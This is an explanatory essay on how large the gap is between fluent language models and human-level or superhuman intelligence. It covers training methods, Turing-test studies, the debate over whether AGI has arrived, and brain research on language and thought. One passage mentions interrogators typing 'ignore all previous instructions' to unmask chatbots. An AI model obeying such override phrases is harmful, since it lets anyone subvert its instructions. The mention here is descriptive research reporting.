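# From Fluent Language to Superhuman Intelligence: How Large Is the Jump?

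## What is the argument that the jump is large?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. People also use the name for chat programs and software agents built on these networks, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their prose is often hard to tell from a person's, and since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 many researchers, executives and ordinary users have concluded that machines at least as intelligent as people must be close. Other researchers think this inference is a mistake. They think that writing like a person is a small part of being intelligent, that the systems' odd errors confirm this, and that most of the distance to such machines remains. Much of the dispute is about what training these systems can and cannot produce.

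### How a language model is made

The unit of text is the token, a word or part of a word. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, estimates that an English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* splits the sentence "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", "is", "great" and the exclamation mark. The software turns each token into a list of numbers, and the network does arithmetic on those lists.

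The network consists of layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight or parameter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, notes that most leading models share a design called the transformer. A transformer uses a mechanism called "attention" to give some parts of the input more influence on the result than others.

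Pretraining comes first. The developers gather a huge body of mostly human text (web pages, books, transcripts) and feed it to the network in stretches. At each point the network must output a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as a prediction of what comes next. Melanie Mitchell (2026), in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, gives the unfinished sentence "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". Suppose that each word is one token and that the text really continues with "deserved". With made-up numbers, one step of training might look like this:

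| Next word | Probability before the step | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|
| expected | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| deserved | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| wanted | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| grapes | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| all other words together | 0.3999 | 0.3899 |

A separate training program measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true next token, here −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. It then works out how a small change in each weight would affect that error and adjusts the weights accordingly. After the step the error is −ln 0.22, about 1.51. Over the whole body of text, pretraining pushes down the average of

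$$-\ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and the tokens before it are the context. To write, the finished model draws a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Nothing in the procedure mentions professors, grades or fairness. Whether a network must acquire something like those concepts in order to predict well is one of the main things the two camps disagree about.

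Developers of the leading systems publish little about their training runs, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents in full the training of a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. The main pretraining run covered 5.5 trillion tokens, or roughly four trillion English words by OpenAI's rule of thumb. Pretraining, including two short follow-up stages, took about 47 of the project's 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips, and all the later tuning took about nine. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole run comes to $2.75 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of a leading commercial system at hundreds of millions of dollars.

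A pretrained model continues text, whether or not the continuation is helpful. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, since web pages often do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this in GPT-3, its model with 175 billion parameters. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests, and trained the model further on those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for each request, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

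Reinforcement learning can also do without human judges where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took a pretrained model and had it attempt each mathematics, programming or logic problem 16 times. A correct final answer earned a reward (so did a correct layout), and nobody graded the reasoning in between. The training program compared each attempt with the others on the same problem:

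$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and a positive $A_i$ makes that attempt more likely in future. If we ignore the layout reward and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, $A_i$ is about +1.73 for each right attempt and about −0.58 for each wrong one. During training, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its written working grew much longer.

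This last kind of training has become more important. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from the training stages after pretraining and from extra computation when models are used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. Developers also connect models to web browsers, memory and other software so that the models can carry out tasks as agents.

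### Fluency, human level and beyond

Fluency means producing text that is grammatical, appropriate and hard to tell from a person's. General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. A human-level system performs about as well as a competent person across the range of mental tasks, and a superhuman system outperforms the best people at nearly all of them.

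The jump consists of two gaps, one from fluency to human level and one from human level to superhuman intelligence. A scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises, shows how wide the second gap is. On most tasks, a "competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" at the 90th, and a "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

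The definition also requires breadth. The same scale classes AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as virtuoso but narrow. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* reports that the philosopher Susan Schneider makes a similar distinction between superintelligence and "savant" systems, which are superhuman at some things and far below people at others. Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), requires a system that "greatly exceeds" people "in virtually all domains of interest".

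Writers disagree on where to set the lower bar, artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines it by the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves full AGI for a system that works on its own at or above expert level on roughly all intellectual tasks. The expert bar puts AGI further from today's systems and closer to superintelligence than the educated-adult bar does, so two people who agree about every fact can still disagree about these distances.

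Some reject the vocabulary altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts disagreeing with the psychologist Steven Pinker over whether "superintelligence" is a coherent concept. Pinker answered with a firm no, while Aaronson gave a qualified yes. He could not give exact conditions for superintelligence, but some things a machine might do would convince him.

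### The argument for a large jump

In numbered form the argument runs:

1. Developers train language models to reproduce human text.
2. A system can produce such text without the abilities that lie behind it in people.
3. The errors that language models make show that those abilities are missing.
4. Intelligence includes much that text does not carry.
5. So the jump from fluent text to human-level intelligence is large, and the jump to superhuman intelligence is larger still.

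When a person clearly explains how to mend a leaking tap, listeners assume, usually correctly, that the person knows something about taps. A network that has processed thousands of such explanations could perhaps produce another without that knowledge. If so, its fluency is weak evidence of ability. But this doesn't show that the ability is absent, so the argument also needs the premise about errors. In support of that premise, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) points out that current models match or beat people on various language tasks yet make mistakes after minor changes that people handle easily. Mitchell calls this unevenness "jagged intelligence."

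The premise that text leaves much out could persuade even a reader who is unmoved by the errors. A model with every ability that shows up in writing might still lack whatever does not. Mitchell's list of what people have and language models lack includes a body, curiosity, constant intervention in the world and care about the consequences of one's actions.

A stronger version of the premise about training is the imitation ceiling, the claim that a system trained to copy people cannot do better than those people. DeepSeek-AI gave a form of this claim as a reason for rewarding correct answers instead of supplying human examples of reasoning.

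### The opposing argument

The reply takes up the same points in the same order:

1. Predicting text is the training goal, and it does not describe what goes on inside the trained network. Later training also rewards correct answers, whether or not they resemble human text.
2. To predict human text well enough, a network has to develop many of the abilities that produced the text.
3. The models' errors show that those abilities are uneven or incomplete, which is different from their being absent.
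4. Text carries a great deal of what people know and how they reason, and developers can add images, tools and practice to supply more.
5. So the remaining jump is small, because more training of the kinds already in use will cover most of it.

Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* defends the point about goals by comparison with evolution, which shaped people for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is thinking about neither. Alexander adds that, according to an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input, so being trained to predict cannot by itself rule out thought. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 interview that Mitchell quotes that predicting text accurately forces a network to learn a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change.

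*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects to treating thought as all or nothing. Mental abilities vary by degree even among people, so a system's errors on a test do not prove that it lacks the ability. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) suggests that language may be the key both to more general AI and to central parts of human intelligence, because people learn largely through language about things they have not experienced.

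Brookings and Mitchell together identify the best-known proponents of each view. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning hold that training on language alone will never be enough. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks developers will have to return to symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules and logic. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that general intelligence requires sentience, which nothing in a language model could support. David Silver of Google DeepMind and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, expect the next advances to come from data that a system generates by acting in its environment.

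On the other side, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that AI capability grows with data, model size and computing power, and also with better algorithms and better use of existing models. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, said in 2023 that AI systems would become much more intelligent than people. Others claim that AI has already reached general intelligence. It is less clear which side Sutskever is on, because he said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

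### Three meanings of "large"

A jump can be large because it takes much more computing power, data and money spent in known ways, because it needs ideas that nobody has had yet, or because it will take many years. People often move from one of these meanings to another without noticing. According to Brookings, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, reported in March 2025 that 76% of 475 researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce general intelligence. A respondent could believe that new ideas are needed and still expect them next year. LeCun's 2024 remark that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades" was about time.

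Suppose, for illustration, that human-level intelligence needed 1,000 times the computing power of today's largest training runs and no new ideas. Reaching that level would take about five years if computing power quadrupled every year, and about ten if it doubled. The jump in resources would be enormous even though no new ideas were needed, and how many years it took would depend on how fast budgets and construction allowed computing power to grow.

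The discovery of missing ideas has no such growth rate, and finding one can reduce the resources needed. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Anyone trying to make GPT-3 helpful by adding parameters would have judged the distance very large. Tuning instead took tens of thousands of sample requests and the work of 40 contractors.

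The opposite combination, few missing ideas but many years, is also possible. If Silver and Sutton are right about experience, and some of that experience can be gained only as fast as crops grow or clinical trials run, then a sound method could still take decades.

The answers may also differ between the two gaps. A forecaster might think human-level intelligence is decades away because researchers lack the necessary ideas, but still expect superhuman intelligence within months of it because human-level machines could take over the research. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, raised that possibility in 1965.

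## Does passing for human in conversation show general intelligence?

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for human in conversation. Language models have now passed a version of his test. Some researchers cite that result as part of their evidence that general intelligence has already arrived. If they are right, no jump remains between fluency and human-level intelligence.

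### What Turing proposed

Turing began with a parlour game in which an interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman who are out of sight, and the man tries to pass for the woman. Turing then gave the man's part to a digital computer. In what researchers now call the standard version, the interrogator exchanges text messages with one person and one machine and has to say which is the person. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell.

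Rapaport (2026) argues in *Has AI Succeeded?* that Turing did not intend his imitation game to reveal whether a machine has some inner property called intelligence. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, and he replaced it with the game. He expected ordinary usage to change so that, by the end of the twentieth century, people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Turing's paper uses the words "intelligence" and "intelligent" only once each outside its title.

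Turing did expect searching questions, though. He compared a one-to-one version of the game to an oral examination, in which the examiner finds out whether a candidate understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Rapaport, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, distinguishes friendly conversation from aggressive probing, and an oral examination is clearly probing. Passing for human under such questioning would be much better evidence of understanding than passing in small talk.

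### The test that language models passed

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in March 2025, recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator held two conversations side by side for five minutes, then chose the witness who seemed human. The analysis covers 1,023 rounds.

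The machine witnesses were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. In one condition, the researchers told the language model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. In the other, they added a persona prompt, in which they told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows each system's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

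| Machine witness | Students | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If judges had noticed no difference between GPT-4.5 and a person, they would have picked GPT-4.5 as the human about 50% of the time. They picked it 73% of the time, so they were usually wrong, because GPT-4.5 in character fitted their idea of a person better than the actual people did.

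The judges' idea of what seemed human had little to do with intellect. They most often explained their verdicts by the witness's writing style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%), and some took a gap in knowledge as a sign of humanity. A model with no gaps in its general knowledge has to hide some of it to pass as human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says these traits are not the mathematical and logical problem-solving he thinks Turing had in mind, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

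GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36% to 73% when it was given the persona prompt. Its weights were identical with and without the prompt, so its knowledge and reasoning skill were the same, and most of what changed was its manner. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a rule-following program from the 1960s, and GPT-4.5 without its persona did no better to within statistical error. Since ELIZA clearly can't do as much as GPT-4.5, we can infer little about a system's abilities from a low score, and not very much from a high one either.

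But the prompt explains only part of the result, since ELIZA could not have used it. Keeping up a character through an unscripted chat, with a stranger who is trying to catch you out, takes a good command of language and some command of social convention. GPT-4.5 lacked the judgement to choose such a character unaided. Jones and Bergen chose it for the model after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven language models.

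The conversations may also have been too short to be a good test. The median was eight messages, about four of them from the interrogator to each witness. Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and tripled the length to a fixed 15 minutes, which raised the median to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used its successor, GPT-5. Even with the extra time, interrogators could not reliably tell the human from GPT-5 or LLaMa. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

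Better questions might have exposed the models. In the five-minute games, interrogators made small talk in 61% of cases and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried known tricks, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few people did this, and those who did may simply have been better judges. Software can also detect differences that people miss. *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* compared the output of nine openly available models with real posts from three social media platforms and found that even the best models remained distinguishable. The models therefore passed for human with ordinary people in ordinary chat, but Jones and Bergen did not give them the kind of oral examination Turing described.

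### The case that general intelligence is already here

Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) answer yes to the title question of their Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* The four come from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. (Leon Bergen, the linguist, is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test.) They open with the 73% result, but their argument does not depend on it.

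The article defines general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth, meaning abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within each. According to Erika Johnson's account of the article for UC San Diego, a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every task, work the way a brain does or outperform people. No person is perfect or masters everything, and the article argues against holding machines to a stricter standard.

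They then apply the method people use to judge whether a colleague understands something, which is to infer it from what the colleague says and does. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for all the evidence. A pleasant chat has many possible explanations, but there are fewer if the same system also produces a correct proof, a working program and a passable short story, and general ability is the natural candidate. They grant that no single test is decisive and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, according to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy site Daily Nous that quotes the article at length.

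Chen and colleagues divide the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. In February 2026, they held that the leading models had reached the expert tier, and that general intelligence does not require the superhuman tier because hardly any person reaches it. Even on their view, models had not yet closed the gap between human-level and superhuman intelligence.

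Much of the article answers objections. One is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text and must therefore fail on truly new problems. This claim can be tested, and the models' success at olympiads counts against it, because the organisers set new problems each year. Another is that the models lack a world model. Chen and colleagues reply that a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. The philosopher Ali Hasan, commenting at Daily Nous, notes that this conflicts with John Searle's well-known argument that a system could give all the right answers and understand nothing. He adds that Chen and colleagues do not address Searle's argument.

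They answer the complaint that models state falsehoods with confidence by saying that people also have false memories and assert them firmly. This is true, but another commenter raises a difference it leaves out. A philosophy professor can usually say in advance which of her answers are likely to be unreliable, based on the topic, and the commenter expects her warnings to match her mistakes much better than a model's would. They also address the complaint that models need vastly more examples than a child, replying that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year. That reply works for judging what a system can do now. It works less well for general intelligence, which was defined earlier to include the ability to learn, because a slow learner is at a disadvantage when the task is new.

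Chen and colleagues also deny that intelligence requires goals of one's own. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. (On the models' lack of a body, they cite Stephen Hawking.) Will Conner, also at Daily Nous, objects that the oracle comparison won't persuade anyone who thinks general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, because they will deny that an oracle is generally intelligent.

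Several of these disputes are about what the word covers. The authors start from a common definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and later call it human-centred bias to demand that such a system do tasks involving movement. The philosopher Daniel Story points out that the definition was already human-centred. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that the authors slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term with its own history. Johnson quotes Chen's conclusion in a more careful form: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." A reader could accept that claim about breadth and level of performance and still expect the models to fail at much of what a competent employee does.

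### Similar answers from different processes

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a reply they published in Nature, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus object to inferring general intelligence from humanlike conversation. They argue that, as psychologists learned decades ago, quite different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and then sorted pictures they had never seen. It would be rash to conclude that the pigeons had all the abilities a person uses for the same task.

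Their other main point is about robustness, meaning performance that holds up when conditions change. Researchers who coined and developed the term "artificial general intelligence" meant flexible competence across many environments, including new ones. A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of problems, and developers can train on similar ones. In medical studies that Marcus and his co-authors cite, models stayed accurate on test questions even with key information missing, but became unstable after small changes. Answering correctly without the necessary information is a bad sign, because the model must have relied on something other than the case in hand.

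They also point to small economic effects, including an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. This is weaker evidence, because how fast firms benefit from a technology depends on cost, law, habit and management as well as on what it can do.

They rely on an experiment about news for direct evidence that models and people reach the same verdict differently. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had six language models label each of 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable from its homepage text. They compared the labels with those of NewsGuard, a company whose experts rate news sites by fixed criteria. The models correctly labeled 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rates unreliable. They did less well on reliable sites, and two of the six labeled about a third of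 them unreliable.

The researchers then removed the homepage and gave the models only the web address. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.78 on the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell only from 0.79 to 0.77. The models evidently based much of their verdict on associations with the outlet's name and very little on reading the page. This fits the critics' account, although a well-informed person could also rate most famous newspapers by name alone.

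In a second experiment, 50 people without special training and a set of software agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure. They chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also ranked openness about ownership in the top three, while people rarely chose it and gave more weight to tone and professional writing.

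The results of this research are less favourable to people than Marcus and his co-authors suggest when they contrast careful human judgement with plausible-sounding model output. On the 27 Italian sites that both groups assessed, the human verdicts showed no meaningful agreement with NewsGuard's, while the agents identified all the unreliable sites but struggled with the reliable ones. Professional fact-checkers look into who owns an outlet, so the agents' criteria were closer to expert practice in that respect. Marcus and his co-authors also write that people often withheld judgement where the models were confident, but both groups in this experiment had to give a final verdict of "reliable" or "unreliable", and the main findings concern those verdicts and the ranking of criteria.

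Loru and colleagues also did not observe how either the people or the models reasoned. They infer it from keywords, rankings and patterns of error, and they suppose that when people put accuracy first this "likely reflects deliberative reasoning", whereas in the models it reflects word associations. That may be true, but it is the point in dispute. Researchers writing in Scientific American about a similar exercise with headlines say that the models' reasons bear "no resemblance to human reasoning", which is hard to reconcile with people and models both putting accuracy first. The experiment by Loru and colleagues does show that people and models can reach the same verdicts in different ways. It does not show that the models' way is worse, and the models judged unreliable sites more accurately than the people did.

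The reply to Chen and colleagues does not need the news experiment, because background knowledge alone affects what can be inferred from behaviour. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, at Daily Nous, gives the example of fruit. A shopper can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If the shopper knows that a nearby workshop makes convincing imitations, a glance is no longer enough, and it is not prejudiced to look harder. People know that engineers built language models out of human writing, so fluent writing from such a system is weaker evidence of a mind than the same writing from a person. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) makes the related charge that the argument is circular, because developers optimise a system to produce the signs of thought and others then cite those signs as proof of thought.

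The objection holds for conversation, since sounding human is close to what pretraining rewards, and the tuning that follows rewards answers that people like. The objection is less convincing for the expert tier, because a model can't produce a valid proof or win a medal just by sounding like an expert. Chen and colleagues' case would be stronger without the Turing test.

### A machine that only looks things up

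In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that conversational ability, however good, could not define intelligence. His example was a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length. Whatever the interrogator types, the machine finds an entry that begins with the exchange so far and sends the next line. It would pass the Turing test every time, but it only looks up replies, and any intelligence in them belongs to the people who wrote the entries.

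The usual reply is that nobody could build it. Suppose, for illustration, that an interrogator sends four messages of ten words each, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The number of possible sequences is

$$\left(1000^{10}\right)^4 = 10^{120}.$$

If only one message in a billion makes sense, $10^{84}$ sequences remain, more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. LLaMa-3.1-405B did well in the Turing test with only 405 billion weights, or about $4 \times 10^{11}$, so its replies can't come from a stored list of conversations. It must compute them by some method that covers a huge number of cases at once.

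Maudlin thinks the size of the table is irrelevant. Block's machine shows that something unintelligent could in principle produce the right outputs, but leaves open how big such a thing must be. Maudlin adds that language models show it need not be bigger than the universe.

His first step seems right, and it rules out defining intelligence as the ability to pass a conversational test. But his remark about language models assumes that they are unintelligent, which the argument was supposed to help decide. Chen and colleagues also don't need a definition. For an inference to the best explanation, intelligence only has to be a better explanation than the rivals that could be true of the system in question, and the impossible table is not one of them. The remaining rival is a compact method that works for the wrong reasons, by relying on associations that usually match the right answer. The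 size argument doesn't rule this out, so somebody has to test the system on cases where those associations lead to a wrong answer.

### Is fluency a step on the way?

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes the first-step fallacy, a term that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The mistake is to assume that today's programs and real intelligence lie on one continuum, so that any improvement counts as progress from one to the other. Many people would reason this way if Chen and colleagues are wrong and human-level intelligence is still to come. They would say that fluent conversation shows the field is well on its way. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

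AI has a long record of such claims. In 1958 the New York Times reported that a simple neural network was the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. Commentators later described IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as a first step in an AI revolution, but its methods had little to do with the advances that followed. ELIZA is a closer case because it held conversations in the 1960s well enough for some users to credit it with human qualities, but GPT-4.5 was built with a different technique rather than with more rules of ELIZA's kind.

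Calling the inference a fallacy doesn't show that its conclusion is false, however, and some first steps do lead to further progress. Mitchell's examples from 2021 include the description of GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence", and she lists carrying on a conversation among the hardest things for machines. Within five years, systems descended from GPT-3 were passing for people in conversation and performing at gold-medal level in olympiads. GPT-3 was evidently a step towards much more than fluent text, though pretraining alone was not enough, and developers also had to add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

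Rising scores can't show whether a model's progress will continue or eventually stall. Improvement on tasks that developers didn't have in mind during training could. If a model gets better at conversation because developers train it on conversation, that gain doesn't show that it will improve at other things. If training on mathematics and programming also makes it better at planning a move to another city or spotting a flaw in a contract, the developers have improved something more general, and it becomes reasonable to expect further gains elsewhere. Results on unfamiliar problems matter for the same reason.

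The scores also have to measure the right thing. Mitchell warns against tests named after the ability their designers hoped to measure, such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Machines outscored people on that benchmark while relying partly on shortcuts, which are statistical cues that happened to go with the right answers. Researchers can check for shortcuts by rewording a problem, adding an irrelevant detail or removing the cue. If performance survives changes that wouldn't trouble a person, shortcuts are unlikely to explain the score. If performance collapses, the earlier score was a poor measure of the system's progress.

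All of this evidence is still behavioural, and Maudlin and Marcus regard behaviour as insufficient by itself. Evidence about process would have to come from inside the network. Suppose researchers found that a model answers questions about a board game by keeping track of the pieces, and that changing its internal record of one piece changes its answers accordingly. It would then be hard to maintain that the model was only matching words, at least for that game. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, expect a deep difference in process, in which people attend to reasons and consequences while language models rely on what sounds plausible. Researchers can look inside the network to partly settle whether training on text can produce anything more than that.

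## Can a machine learn to think from text alone?

Some adults who lose nearly all their language to brain damage can still do arithmetic, play chess and work out what other people believe. Several critics of AI conclude that a network trained on text learns language but gains little of the other abilities these patients keep. Others reply that people were thinking when they wrote the text, so a network that predicts their words well may have to learn something about how they think. Some researchers have tested this reply by looking inside trained networks. Others have tried to prove mathematically that no machine can learn to behave like a person from examples in any practical amount of time.

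### Language and thought in the brain

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews two decades of brain research, starting with the language network, a set of connected areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, that respond when a person understands or produces sentences. They respond in much the same way to speech, writing and sign language. Researchers locate these areas in each volunteer with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They compare the response to sentences with the response to strings of made-up words. The language network responds little when the volunteer then does sums, solves logic problems, reads computer code or thinks about what somebody else believes. Mathematics and unfamiliar problems activate a different set of areas, the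 multiple demand network, and reasoning about other minds activates another.

A brain scan shows which areas are active during a task, but not which ones the task requires. To find out, researchers study people with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested two people, S.A. and G.S., who had extensive damage to the language areas, caused in one case by a stroke and in the other by an infection beneath the skull. Both scored at or below chance at matching sentences to meanings.

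The researchers gave both patients puzzles that need no words. In one, they had to find the rule that turns one list of numbers into another. If [5, 7] becomes [7, 5, 7] and [6, 8] becomes [8, 6, 8], the rule could be to copy the last number to the front, so [8, 4, 2] should become [2, 8, 4, 2]. According to SciTechDaily's *The Brain Can Reason Without Language, MIT Study Finds*, both patients did as well as the control group, even on the harder puzzles, and used gestures or drawings to show the rules they had found. On a standard test that involves picking the shape that completes a pattern, S.A. scored 25 out of 30 and G.S. scored 26.

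In the same project, healthy volunteers in a scanner solved similar puzzles and "if–then" arguments written in words. Kean and colleagues separated the logic from the reading by comparing hard arguments with similarly worded easy ones. The language network showed little or no extra response to the hard ones. The patients could not attempt the worded arguments, so the evidence that deduction survives aphasia comes from the shape puzzles, which require guessing rules as well as deduction.

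*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia or language delay* (2015) disputes the interpretation of such cases, arguing that many patients described as severely aphasic have mainly lost grammar. They can still match single words to pictures, and may still have some inner speech. Patients who fail even at matching words to pictures do badly on reasoning tests. S.A. seems to belong to the milder group. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, a patient with the same initials, almost certainly the same person, did well at matching words to pictures despite very poor grammar.

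Fedorenko and her co-authors reply that the language areas lie close to areas used for reasoning, so a large injury often damages both. That would produce the pattern in the 2015 paper even if reasoning never uses language. The scans also support their view, since they don't depend on the choice of patients. Still, the separation is not total, because the study with S.A. found that language areas respond when healthy people judge events shown in pictures, although the two patients could make such judgements without those areas. The safest reading is that adults can do a lot of reasoning without grammar, and probably without most of their language.

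There is also evidence that language can survive when thinking is impaired. Fedorenko and colleagues cite Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that causes intellectual disability but leaves grammar and word meaning close to normal, and people with brain injuries who speak fluently but reason poorly. These cases are the nearest human parallel to the fluency without reasoning that critics see in language models, although these people understand far more about their surroundings than the parallel suggests.

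Language may still play a role in learning to think. Kean and colleagues state that their results concern mature brains. Some deaf children spend years without accessible language because their parents can't sign. Fedorenko and colleagues report that these children can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, but that some kinds of reasoning develop late and the lack of language harms many aspects of their mental lives. Their explanation is that language is a critical source of information about the world. This matters for machines because a language model uses text mainly as a source of information.

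### Knowing a language and using it

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2024) use the findings about the brain to assess machines. They distinguish formal competence (knowledge of a language's rules and patterns) from functional competence (the ability to use language to do things in the world). Someone with formal competence knows that "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table" needs "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. Functional competence includes working out that a locked cabinet will stay shut until somebody fetches the keys. It draws on reasoning, general knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people, all of which rely on brain areas outside the language network.

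By their account, language models had largely mastered formal competence in English. On a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, one network that learned from about as many words as a child hears scored 86%, while people scored 89%. Models also learned a rare construction, including a form ("Surprising though I know it may be") that appears only 58 times in seven billion sentences. Linguists had long argued that a machine could never learn such things from statistics alone.

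Functional competence was patchier. Models could correctly write sentences like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but had trouble inferring from such a sentence that if the syntax improves, so do the semantics. Mahowald and colleagues therefore proposed that predicting the next word gives a model formal competence but not necessarily functional competence. They pointed out that science, common sense and everyday facts can all be put into words, so a model can learn much of them from text. They considered it an open question how far such learning can go.

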